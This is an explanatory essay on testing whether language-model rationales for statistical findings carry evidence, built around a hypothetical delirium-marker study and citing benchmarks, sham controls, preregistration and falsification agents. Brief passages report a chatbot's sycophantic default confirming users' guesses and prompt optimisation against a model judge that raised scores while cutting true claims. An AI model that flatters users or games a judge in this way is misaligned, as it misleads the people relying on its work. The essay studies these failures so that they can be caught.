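Semmelweis had strong evidence of an effect without knowing about bacteria, as did John Snow when he traced cholera in London to a water pump. In both cases the pattern held up under a change that could have broken it. A missing mechanism is therefore a weak objection to a finding with that kind of support, though it's a more reasonable objection to one that rests on a single p-value of 0.03.

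### What gives a rationale weight

A rationale counts as evidence only if evidence from outside the result supports its links. Much research connects surgery with inflammation, and some connects inflammation with delirium, but this doesn't show that marker 7 belongs in the chain. A laboratory study showing that the marker rises only when the immune system is active would help, and would have helped even if the team had never run its tests.

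The rationale also has to exclude some outcomes. Karl Popper complained that Freudian psychoanalysis could explain any behaviour, and so never risked being wrong. A mechanism that would have explained a low level of marker 7 equally well deserves no credit for explaining a high one. A mechanism would deserve more credit if its known details implied that the level would be high, that the risk would rise with the level, and that there would be little effect after operations that barely injure the patient.

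Finally, the rationale should lead to new predictions that come true. A claim gains *corroboration* when it passes a test it could have failed. The team might predict that the barrier will leak more in new patients with high levels of marker 7. But age might both raise the marker and weaken the barrier, so this prediction could come true even if the mechanism were wrong. A sharper prediction is that, among patients of the same age, a drug that blocks the inflammation will prevent delirium mainly in those with high levels of the marker. If a randomised trial confirmed that, the team would have good evidence for the mechanism, whether an immunologist or a language model had first proposed it.

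## How can a researcher test whether an explanation separates real findings from noise?

The marker 7 team can create some findings that are only noise and have the model explain those too, to measure how often it writes an equally good rationale for a marker with no effect. The team can also ask the model to explain the opposite result, have it predict results it hasn't seen, or test what an explanation implies about patients nobody has analysed yet.

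### Sham findings

A *sham finding* comes from running the full procedure on data with the real effect removed. The marker 7 team could run the test like this:

1. Shuffle the column that records who became delirious and leave the twenty marker columns alone. The markers still rise and fall together, but any link with delirium is now due to chance.
2. Run all twenty tests and pick the marker with the lowest p-value, as before. If that p-value is nowhere near as low as 0.03, shuffle again.
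3. In a new conversation, ask the model why a high (or low) level of that marker would lead to delirium, in the same words as the original question.
4. Repeat until there are 20 sham rationales. Then collect 20 more, in the same way, for markers whose link with delirium later studies have confirmed.
5. Mix the 40 rationales and have colleagues who don't know which are which accept or reject each one.

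The second step is easy to leave out, but Kamitani and Shirakawa say the negative control has to include the rule for choosing what to report. A marker picked at random from shuffled data would usually have an unremarkable p-value, so the model or the judges might recognise it as a sham. The first step differs slightly from the method of Rewolinski and colleagues, who shuffled every column separately. Shuffling that way would also break the links among the markers and make chance findings more frequent than they are in the team's data.

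Suppose the judges accept 18 of the 20 rationales for real findings and 16 of the 20 for shams. The estimated likelihood ratio of an accepted rationale is then

$$\frac{18/20}{16/20} = \frac{0.90}{0.80} = 1.125$$

If the statistics alone gave marker 7 a 28% chance of being real, an accepted rationale would raise that to about 30%. But the ratio is very uncertain with so few rationales. Its approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.86 to 1.46, which would put the chance anywhere from 25% to 36%. Even with 100 rationales of each kind and the same acceptance rates, the interval would be about 1.00 to 1.27, so the team could still hardly rule out that acceptance is uninformative. The ratio for a rejection, based on 4 rejected shams and 2 rejected real findings, is even less certain.

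The estimate can also be biased. If the 20 real findings are well known, the model's training data will have covered them and the judges may recognise them, which makes the rationales look more diagnostic than they would be for a new result. Shams that happen to be true have the opposite effect. Shuffling removes the evidence that a marker is linked to delirium but doesn't change the biology, so if the selected marker really is linked, its sham rationale may be correct. The same can happen if the team makes shams by relabelling, such as by presenting marker 7's numbers under the name of a marker that showed nothing.

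In the largest test of this kind, *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 4,146 lists of genes with a known common function and gradually replaced the genes with random ones. At each stage, GPT-4o proposed up to five functions for every list and gave each a confidence score from 0 to 1. Its average confidence was 0.75 for the original lists and 0.69 for entirely random ones, and it proposed nearly the maximum number of functions throughout. In the earlier test by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 declined to name most random gene lists, but its prompt told it what to answer if it found nothing. That instruction may explain much of the difference.

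Tan and colleagues then tested each proposal statistically using *embeddings*, which convert texts into series of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A proposed function passed if it was significantly closer to the descriptions of the genes on the list than to those of other genes, by more than a negligible margin. The pass rate was 83.2% for the original lists, 43.2% for half-random lists and 6.4% for fully random lists. GPT-4o's own confidence, by contrast, barely differed between the original and fully random lists.

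This test can reject a function that has little to do with the genes, but it can't show whether the experiment that produced the list was sound. If a team picked genes at random from twenty inflammation markers, "inflammation" would pass. The statistics also assume that the genes on a list are independent, which they aren't. The test also can't distinguish a gene that activates a process from one that suppresses it, because texts about the two are similar.

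### Reversed results

In 1949 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld reviewed *The American Soldier*, a large study of US troops in the Second World War. He began with a list of findings, each the opposite of what the study had found, and gave a short explanation for each. For example, he wrote that better-educated men had shown more signs of neurosis because intellectuals are less stable than the man in the street, and that soldiers from the South had coped better with the heat of the Pacific islands because they were used to hot weather. He told readers only after the list that the findings were reversed, and the true results would have seemed just as obvious.

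To run this test, the marker 7 team opens two new conversations. In one it tells the model that delirious patients had high levels of the marker, and in the other that they had low levels, with everything else the same. Judges who don't know the real result then rate both rationales. If they find the two equally convincing, the team should not credit the rationale for matching the direction of the result. Pairs of rationales from many findings give a more reliable answer than a single pair.

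When a marker is poorly understood, a biologist could reasonably defend an effect in either direction. Equally good rationales for the reported and reversed results would then reflect the state of the field, and wouldn't show that the model reasons badly or that the finding is false. A difference between the rationales can also mislead, because a model that has memorised the published result may write a weaker case for the reversal, or dispute it, without any insight into the mechanism.

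Researchers can also do this to their own interpretations. Tan and colleagues applied their method to the effects of a drug on breast cancer cells, and it favoured "cell adhesion and extracellular matrix interaction". For further support, they looked at genes whose activity predicts how strongly cancer cells respond to the drug. High activity of two relevant genes went with a stronger response, but high activity of a third went with a weaker one. They took the exception as a sign that the response is specific to certain interactions between cells and their surroundings. If the third gene had behaved like the other two, they would presumably have counted that as support as well.

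### Blind prediction

A model that sees only the plan of a study can't fit its explanation to the result. The team would describe the patients, the operation and the twenty markers, and ask for three probabilities for each marker: that its level is higher in delirious patients, that it is lower, and that it is not meaningfully different. The team would save the answers before showing the model any data. One correct forecast proves little, so the team should score forecasts across many markers or many studies.

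Asking a model about all three outcomes (higher, lower and no effect) can prevent a spurious finding. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, at first asked models only how likely an effect was to be *higher* under some condition, and took 100 minus the answer as the probability of *lower*. That figure wrongly included the chance of no effect, so true "lower" claims never counted as surprising, although they made up more than half of the true claims. Yang and Shi then confirmed an improvement in three preregistered stages, but it disappeared when they corrected the question.

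*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, an early test of how accurate such forecasts are. The researchers took 200 abstracts from a neuroscience journal and wrote a second version of each with a substantially different result. They measured which version was less surprising to a model as text and counted that as the model's choice. The models of the time picked the original 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Because the test compares a model's response to real and altered results, it also works as a kind of reversal test, and it shows that the two were not equally plausible to the models.

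The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed between the original and altered abstracts, so they must have used the background and methods as well as the wording of those sentences. They also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, and a statistical check found no sign that they had memorised the texts. However, they were predicting what a journal had published. If some of the published findings were spurious, the models would score as well for predicting those as for predicting real ones.

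Scores are much lower on harder questions. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025, many requiring a number or a free-form answer. Models got 14% to 26% right and human experts about 20%. The experts could tell which outcomes they were able to predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome.

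More recent models can forecast some kinds of experiment fairly well. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five models predict how 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The models got the direction right for 69% to 82% of the changes. Predictions from the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes ($R^2 = 0.49$). Every model underestimated the size of large changes in score.

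Yang and Shi's study gives the clearest evidence that a model's prior judgement can be informative, because they could check every claim against two public tables of machine-learning results. One table covers every network in a family of designs, and the other covers every combination of certain training settings. A typical claim was that changing one part of a network helps more when another part is set a certain way. They measured how often a model gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The figure was between 88% and 95% for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and between 67% and 72% for the smaller Claude models.

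They also tested whether a model could select its best hypotheses. Of the 1,740 possible claims about network designs, only 198 are true, but 79% of the claims that Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed in sets of ten were true. When it instead drafted 30 claims and picked ten in a separate step, 83% were true. The instructions for that step were to keep claims it believed but expected other models to doubt. To measure how far a set of claims beat expectations, the researchers calculated

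$$R = \sum_h (T_h - \pi_h)$$

where $T_h$ is 1 if claim $h$ is true and 0 if not, and $\pi_h$ is its probability according to a panel of other models, adjusted to match how often such claims are true. The selection step raised R by 1.77 per set of ten, a preregistered result.

Part of this gain (0.73) came from avoiding false claims that the panel expected to be true, and the rest came from true claims. The gain also depended on a few recurring claims, and the result covers only one model and one table. The claims Sonnet kept were not the ones it rated likely when asked separately, so it isn't clear how it chose them.

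Ratings from a model judge were a poor substitute for checking. Yang and Shi had an automatic optimiser revise the instructions to raise the scores that Opus gave for novelty and quality. The revised instructions banned the two types of claim that were most often true, "because experts find them obvious". The scores rose, but the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%, depending on the model and the table. This was a single run of the optimiser, but any team that rewrites its prompt until another model rates the rationales highly risks the same problem.

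The main threat to a blind test is that the model may remember the results. Both of Yang and Shi's tables are public, so the models may have seen them or papers about them. The simplest protection is to use results newer than the model's training data, as Sehwag and colleagues did. Researchers can also change the information in the prompt and check whether the forecast changes with it. In *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, researchers reversed the figures for people's own willingness to act, so that high became low. GPT's average error rose from 13.2 to 18.5 percentage points, so it was using those figures. Claude's rose only from 5.4 to 6.2, so it may have relied partly on what it remembered about the countries. Hiding the names of the markers would also prevent recall, but the model would then have no biology to reason from.

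### Withheld consequences

The team could set aside some patients' data and write questions about what the proposed mechanism implies for those patients, such as whether the link with delirium is weaker after minor operations. A colleague who has read the explanation but not seen the data answers each question with "higher", "lower" or "no change". Another colleague answers the same questions without reading the explanation. The team then checks both sets of answers against the data and compares the two scores.

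Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark on this idea, called MechHypoBench, in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*. They took mechanisms from published papers, turned them into equations, and used the equations to generate results under conditions from real scientific datasets. An AI agent analysed some of these results and wrote an explanation in words. A separate model then read the explanation, without the data, and predicted what would happen when one condition changed. They used a separate model because the agent could have answered from patterns in the data that its explanation never mentions. The table shows the share of correct predictions over 300 tasks.

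| What the separate model read | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The true mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| The true mechanism, in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| The best agent's explanation | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| A mismatched explanation | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No explanation | 16.7% | 16.8% |

The best agent (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a library of scientific instructions) had clearly learned something about the mechanisms, but its explanations were much less useful than a correct description in words. Several other agents scored no better on the hard tasks than a mismatched explanation did. Some of those scores were low because agents often failed to deliver a valid answer in time, and Xie and colleagues scored such cases as if there were no explanation. In a smaller experiment, giving agents a summary of the patterns in the data raised their scores by 10 percentage points, which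 suggests they had overlooked useful evidence.

The mismatched explanations show why the test needs a control. Well over a third of the predictions made from them were correct, even though they had nothing to do with the task. They also led the separate model to make confident mistakes, so they scored worse than no explanation on a measure that penalises such mistakes.

In a hospital, the control without an explanation would score much higher than 17%, because a doctor who has never heard of marker 7 can still predict that delirium will be more common in older patients. Xie and colleagues had removed the scientific names from their data, so the separate model couldn't rely on general knowledge in this way. The hospital team should therefore choose questions that people can't answer well without the explanation, and judge the explanation only by the improvement over the control.

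### Can the model weigh the evidence itself?

To save work, a team might prefer to show the model everything and ask how likely the finding is to be true. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested how well models do this. Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, contains about 96,000 hypotheses from published data on how drugs change gene activity in cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants affect human traits. For each hypothesis, a model receives up to 16 related results and gives the probability that a further experiment supports it. Half of the hypotheses are true.

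Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rated a true hypothesis above a false one about 75% and 74% of the time, but their probabilities were much less useful. The researchers scored these probabilities with the *Brier score*, the average of $(p - \theta)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $\theta$ is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Neither model did significantly better than 0.25, mainly because their probabilities were too low overall. Low probabilities might suit a field where few hypotheses are true. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their ranking of the hypotheses worse.

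The models also overreacted to evidence. Igoe and colleagues compared how far each new result moved a model's odds with how far it should have, given how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. They defined a number β so that when a model multiplies its odds by a factor $F$, the justified factor is on average $F^{\beta}$. A well-calibrated model has β = 1. Qwen3, an open model, had β = 0.13 when it answered without first writing out its reasoning, and the two leading models had values between 0.13 and 0.89. If β were 0.5, for example, a model that multiplied the odds of marker 7 by five should have multiplied them by about 2.2, raising the probability from 28% to 47% instead of 66%.

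Training fixed much of this. The researchers trained Qwen3 with a reward of $1 - (p - \theta)^2$ for each forecast. If a hypothesis is true with probability $q$, the expected reward is highest when the model answers $p = q$. One trained version reached β = 0.89. Another, trained with a related method, had the best Brier score (0.177) and ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time, but its β was only 0.41. So a model can give good final probabilities and still react too strongly to individual results.

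The benefit carried over only partly to new areas. When the researchers trained a model on two of the three areas and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The scale may have held only because half of the hypotheses in every area were true. EDB-Bio also presents the evidence as short, structured experimental results, without persuasive rationales. Before trusting a model's probability for marker 7, the team would need to test the model on many earlier marker findings, both real and spurious, whose outcomes the team already knows.

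## How should a generated hypothesis be handled from first result to publication?

The marker 7 team should decide how strong its statistical evidence is before it asks a model to explain the result, and then treat the explanation as a hypothesis to test in the next study. Most of these steps take an hour or two. Testing on new patients is slow and expensive, but it does far more than the other steps to distinguish a real finding from a fluke.

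### Before asking for a rationale

The team first counts its tests. It ran twenty, so the simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies the p-value of 0.03 by twenty to give 0.60. The count should include unreported analyses, such as a second definition of delirium or a run without the oldest patients.

Next, the team writes down how likely it thinks the association is to be real and what result would change its mind. If the twenty markers shared a 10% chance of containing one real effect, the probability for marker 7 is at most 1.7%. The team dates the note, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how strongly they would have expected it (*hindsight bias*). In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) had students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who didn't know the winner gave the side they were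 asked about a 48% chance on average. Those who had read that this side won said they would have given it 58%. The team has already seen its result, so its note can't be free of hindsight, but the team writes it before anyone reads the rationale.

A bioinformatician writing in 2026 about analyses run by coding agents gives another reason for such a note. The bioinformatician says that after several rounds, a researcher can no longer tell whether the results are pleasing, disappointing or confusing, and suggests forming a strong opinion before starting the agent and expecting to be proved wrong. This is an anecdote, and nobody has measured how common the experience is.

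### Asking for rival explanations

The team originally asked why a high level of marker 7 would lead to delirium, which gave the model a hypothesis to support. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested what happens when people share a hypothesis with a chatbot. They asked 557 online volunteers to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was that all three are even. In each of three rounds, the volunteers told GPT-5.1 their guess, rated their confidence and received another example.

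With the chatbot's default behaviour, 5.9% of people found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the examples were random sets of even numbers, chosen without regard to the guess. When the chatbot was instructed to pick examples that contradicted the guess, 14.1% found the rule, and when it was instructed to confirm the guess, 8.4% did. The default chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one that deliberately agreed with them. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, which may exaggerate its lead.

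Batista and Griffiths show that even a perfectly rational person would be misled. Suppose someone sees data $d_0$, adopts a hypothesis, and then gets an example $d_1$ that the chatbot generated to fit it. If the person treats $d_1$ as independent evidence, then, averaged over the hypotheses people might adopt,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\big] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

As a group, people get no closer to the truth, but each becomes surer of the hypothesis they happened to start with. A model that answers the marker 7 question with supporting biology may have a similar effect, although number sequences are much simpler than a scientific literature.

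A better request gives the model all twenty results in a new conversation, without saying which explanation the team prefers. It asks for the strongest case for each of these:

- chance, given twenty tests
- a fault in the study, such as a laboratory that processed some samples later than others
- another cause, such as age or poor kidney function, that raises both the marker and the risk of delirium
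- a real link through inflammation

The cases should be about equally long, since readers find longer explanations more satisfying. For each case, the model should also describe an observation that would be likely if that explanation were right and unlikely if the others were.

Most of the evidence for asking about rival explanations comes from research on people. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied *anchoring*, in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected.

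Considering the opposite doesn't always help much. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, it lowered some inflated ratings of a supplier by about a third of a standard deviation and left others unchanged. Even those reductions would not be significant in an ordinary two-sided test. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that the technique may work by making people split the difference between two possibilities. If the right figure for marker 7 was 1.7%, a team that moved from 66% to 50% would be less biased but still far too confident.

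### Do more alternatives help?

Asking people for many alternatives can backfire. Sanna and colleagues told some of their students who had won the war and asked them for two or ten ways the other side could have won. The table shows the average probability the students gave to the actual outcome. (The first experiment asked about the losing side, so its figures are 100% minus the answers.)

| Group | Experiment 1 (56 students) | Experiment 2 (79 students) |
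|---|---|---|
| Not told who won | 45% | 48% |
| Told, listed nothing | not tested | 58% |
| Told, asked for two alternatives | 55% | 54% |
| Told, asked for ten alternatives | 76% | 68% |

Students asked for ten alternatives found the actual outcome more inevitable than any other group did, although they had thought of more ways it could have gone differently. They rated the task as hard, and Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that few alternatives existed. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a similar effect disappeared when people attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. Asking for two alternatives did no harm, but it wasn't significantly better than asking for none.

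These experiments were small, and the proposed mechanism is in doubt. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) argues that publication bias can fully explain 200 significant results on how the ease of recalling things affects judgement, and that the only registered replication is consistent with this. The backfire effect may therefore be weaker than it appears in the table, or absent.

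A language model can list ten alternatives without any effort from the team, so the feeling of difficulty should not arise. But the model could list as many for a true finding. If the team took the length of the list as a sign that marker 7 was doubtful, it would make the original mistake in the other direction.

*Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) provides the closest evidence on ready-made alternatives, though no AI was involved. The researchers told 366 people about a study in which risk-taking firefighters did better, then admitted that they had invented it. Afterwards, 251 people still leaned towards the false belief. Their average rating had risen from about 4.0 to about 5.3 on a seven-point scale, where 4 means no relationship. Some then wrote at least three arguments for the opposite view, which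 brought their average down to 4.8. Others read three arguments that the researchers supplied, and their average fell to 3.9, roughly where they had started.

Supplied arguments thus worked much better than those people came up with themselves. This is encouraging for model-written alternatives, but the belief in this experiment had lost its only support. Siebert and Siebert did not test whether the same three arguments would also have led people to give up a well-supported belief. Results were mixed in the experiments where models wrote arguments for both sides, and no one appears to have tried this with researchers.

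Until someone does, asking for a few strong rival explanations with testable consequences is safer than asking for a long list. The team should also judge the explanations itself. *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation* (2025) recommends that a model raise objections and leave the verdict to the group, because people may defer to the model instead of evaluating the arguments themselves.

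### Testing the prediction on new patients

The rationale becomes useful when the team turns it into a prediction that could fail. For example, the team might predict that patients who become delirious within three days of surgery had higher levels of marker 7 before it, after adjustment for age and kidney function. A *preregistration* is a dated public record, made before the data exist, of the prediction, the sample size, the statistical test and the rules for excluding patients. The team should also list the explanations it would accept if the prediction failed. A change of laboratory test might be one, but only if the team lists it in advance.

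The new study has to be larger than the first. A p-value of 0.03 corresponds to an effect 2.17 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly that large, a second study of 200 patients has only about a 58% chance of reaching p < 0.05. For a 90% chance, the effect would have to be about 3.24 standard errors from zero, which requires

$$200 \times \left(\frac{3.24}{2.17}\right)^2 \approx 446$$

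patients. Even this may be too few, because picking the best of twenty markers tends to exaggerate the effect.

If the larger study has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, it provides much stronger evidence than any rationale. A marker with no effect would give a significant result in the predicted direction only 2.5% of the time, so such a result has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.025, or 36. It would raise a probability from 28% to 93%, or from 1.7% to 39%. Failure to get such a result would lower the same starting probabilities to about 4% and 0.2%. These figures account for chance but not for bias from sources such as an inadequate adjustment for age.

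Preregistration gives much less protection when the data already exist, because the researcher may have tried the analysis before registering it. This is a particular problem when a language model produces the data, for instance by reading nurses' notes and marking which patients seem confused. The researcher could reword the prompt until the labels gave the desired result, then preregister that prompt. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers commit to their prompts and settings, then run the analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards.

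Thomas and colleagues tested this with 20 models and 11 configurations (combinations of prompt and settings) on two tasks where the true effect was zero. One task was to find AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases on this task and 72.7% on the other, so the method failed to catch about a quarter of the false effects. In a preregistered test on a newly released model, the false effect disappeared for six of seven configurations. Some of the effects that disappeared may have been minor fluctuations, because they counted a shift of only three percentage points as a false effect.

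*Registered reports* take preregistration further. A journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data, and commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. In 2021, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared the two formats in psychology and found that 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of 71 registered reports. Selection of positive results probably explains much of the gap. But many of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, so the gap doesn't measure how many ordinary findings are false. If a journal accepted the marker 7 team's plan in advance, the team would also not need an attractive mechanism to get the paper published.

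### Automated attempts at falsification

While it waits for new patients, the team could have AI agents test what its hypothesis implies in existing data. POPPER, a system described by Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, does this with a limit on false positives. It takes a hypothesis such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" and repeats these steps:

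1. One agent proposes a test of something the hypothesis implies. It sees the names and descriptions of the available data and the results of earlier tests, but not the data themselves.
2. A checker discards tests that have too little to do with the hypothesis.
3. A second agent writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value.
4. The system adds this result to the evidence so far, then accepts the hypothesis, continues, or stops after a maximum number of tests.

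This kind of stopping makes ordinary p-values unreliable. Simmons and colleagues showed that adding observations after a non-significant test pushes the false-positive rate above 5%. POPPER therefore converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. An e-value works like the payout on a one-pound bet at fair odds. A gambler who keeps reinvesting the winnings has at most a 10% chance of ever turning one pound into ten, whatever rule they use for stopping. POPPER likewise multiplies its e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10, which limits the false-positive rate to 10%.

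The conversion formula is

$$e = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1$$

In the ZAP70 example, the numbers match $\kappa = 1/2$, so $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. The first test looked for physical interactions between proteins and gave p = 1.0, which makes the e-value 0.5. The second found that ZAP70's activity was correlated with that of related genes (p = 0.0088), which raised the product to 2.67. The third test produced no p-value, and the final product implies that it was given an e-value of 0.5. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave p = 0.00047 and raised the product to 30.78, well past 10. Marker 7's p-value of 0.03 would give an e-value of only 2.9, even before correcting for the other nineteen tests.

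Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of their datasets. The table shows how often three versions of the system accepted a hypothesis on shuffled data. The target was at most 10%.

| Version | Six mixed fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Combining p-values by Fisher's older method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |

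The full system stayed close to its limit, though 10.3% is slightly above it, and accepted 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. Nine computational biologists did about as well on the interleukin-2 task but took almost ten times as long. With so few experts, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. The results also depended on the underlying model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. Misread p-values caused 36% of failures, more than any other problem.

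POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the researcher's hypothesis as its name suggests. Each significant test therefore counts in the researcher's favour, and a test that finds nothing only lowers the total. The verdict can be "validated" or "not validated", but not "refuted". The shuffled data contain no hidden causes such as age, so the 10% limit applies to chance and not to bias.

### Agents that attack a claim

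In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) want agents to try to refute claims directly. They argue that researchers have always known they should look for ways their results could be wrong, but serious checks took time that they could spend writing papers. An agent that can produce a publishable analysis with almost no effort can attempt a refutation just as easily, so researchers have little excuse for leaving one out. Fa and Culjak propose that journals require an analysis package that others can run, and encourage reviewers to have an agent try to refute the main claim.

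In a demonstration of how easily an agent can support a chosen conclusion, two agents analysed the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D were less depressed, and the other to find no relationship. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10-unit increase in vitamin D (p = 0.0006), and the second found no significant association (p = 0.855).

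The two results conflict less than the p-values suggest. The second agent's 95% confidence interval, in the same units, runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, so it includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had chosen a less precise analysis, which could not rule out such a tiny effect.

This example also shows a weakness in the proposal. An agent found nothing when told to, so an agent told to refute the marker 7 result will probably succeed too. The team should therefore first test the attacking agent on some well-established findings, and discount any objection that would also refute those.

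An agent's choice of tests also needs attention. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had eleven models play a number game like the one above, choosing their own examples to test. The models often tested examples that fitted their current guess, and models that did this more tended to find the rule less often. Prompts adapted from research on people, such as one to try an example with an opposite property, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%.

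Those averages match the results for the six models that reasoned at length before answering. For the other five, the opposite-property prompt raised the success rate from about 19% to 25%, while a prompt to track a rule and its complement together lowered it to about 13%. An instruction to look for counterexamples is therefore worth adding, but the team should check that it helps the model they are using.

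Fa and Culjak argue more broadly that no amount of reanalysis replaces an experiment. They accept that POPPER shows automated attempts at falsification are feasible, but note that it has worked only on existing databases. An agent could reanalyse the data from the 200 patients in ten ways without learning whether marker 7 is high in anyone else.

### When no second dataset exists

Researchers may be unable to recruit new patients, particularly for a rare disease or at a small hospital. The marker 7 team can no longer set aside half of its existing data to test the hypothesis, because it has already looked at all of it. Even if the team had split the data at the start, with 100 patients in each half, an effect as large as the one observed would have reached significance in the second half only about a third of the time.

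The team can still shuffle the delirium column thousands of times, rerun all twenty tests each time, and calculate the proportion of shuffles in which the smallest p-value is 0.03 or lower. That proportion is a p-value that accounts for all twenty tests, and it will probably be somewhat below the 0.46 that independent markers would give. The procedure requires no new patients and takes an afternoon.

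Another hospital may have stored blood or records from similar patients. The team can preregister its prediction before any member sees those data, and ask the hospital to confirm in writing that nobody has yet compared marker 7 with delirium there. This test is weaker than one using data that don't exist yet, because it relies on trust, but it's much better than reanalysing data from the original patients.

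Testing further consequences of the mechanism in the original 200 patients is less useful than it seems, because if the delirious patients happened by chance to have more active immune systems, their other inflammatory markers would be high too, and each would appear to confirm the mechanism. If none of these options is available, the finding remains a lead, and the most useful thing the team can do is publish all twenty results so that others can combine them with their own.

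The team can ask a model for fifty mechanisms and read through them without preregistering a test for each one. This should reassure researchers who object that exploration depends on loose ideas and that such a requirement would kill most of them early. The checks matter once someone wants to spend money on an idea or publish it as a finding. Having one person argue hard for a hypothesis can also be useful, provided that others evaluate the argument. The checks should match what is at stake. Counting the tests is always worth doing, while a study of 450 patients makes sense only for a marker that might change treatment.

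### Writing the paper

If the team publishes before it has new data, the methods or results section might include a statement like this:

> We tested 20 markers and had no hypothesis about marker 7 beforehand. Its p-value was 0.03, or 0.60 after correction for 20 tests. After seeing this result, we asked a language model to explain it. The mechanism in the discussion is based on the model's reply, and we have not tested it.

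The disclosure that Kerr and Rubin debated covers only when the researcher formed the hypothesis. For a generated hypothesis, readers also need the model's name and version, the exact prompt, what information the model had about the results, and how many replies the team requested before choosing one. The number of replies matters because choosing one rationale from ten is itself a form of selection. An appendix can hold the full exchange, including the argument that the result arose by chance.

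The mechanism should appear in the discussion, after the complete results, and not in the title or abstract, which many people read without the rest of the paper. Verbs should also distinguish what was observed from what was hypothesised. "Marker 7 was higher in patients who became delirious" reports an observation, whereas "marker 7 reflects an inflammatory process that leads to delirium" states the model's hypothesis as a fact.

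No one seems to have tested whether such labels keep readers from overrating a generated mechanism. Belief persisted in the firefighter experiments, which gives some reason to doubt that they do. Siebert and Siebert also tried a warning that explained belief perseverance and reminded people that the study was invented. It removed about a third of the shift that remained in the untreated group. A label on the marker 7 mechanism may have about the same effect, so it is also reasonable to leave the mechanism out until it has been tested.
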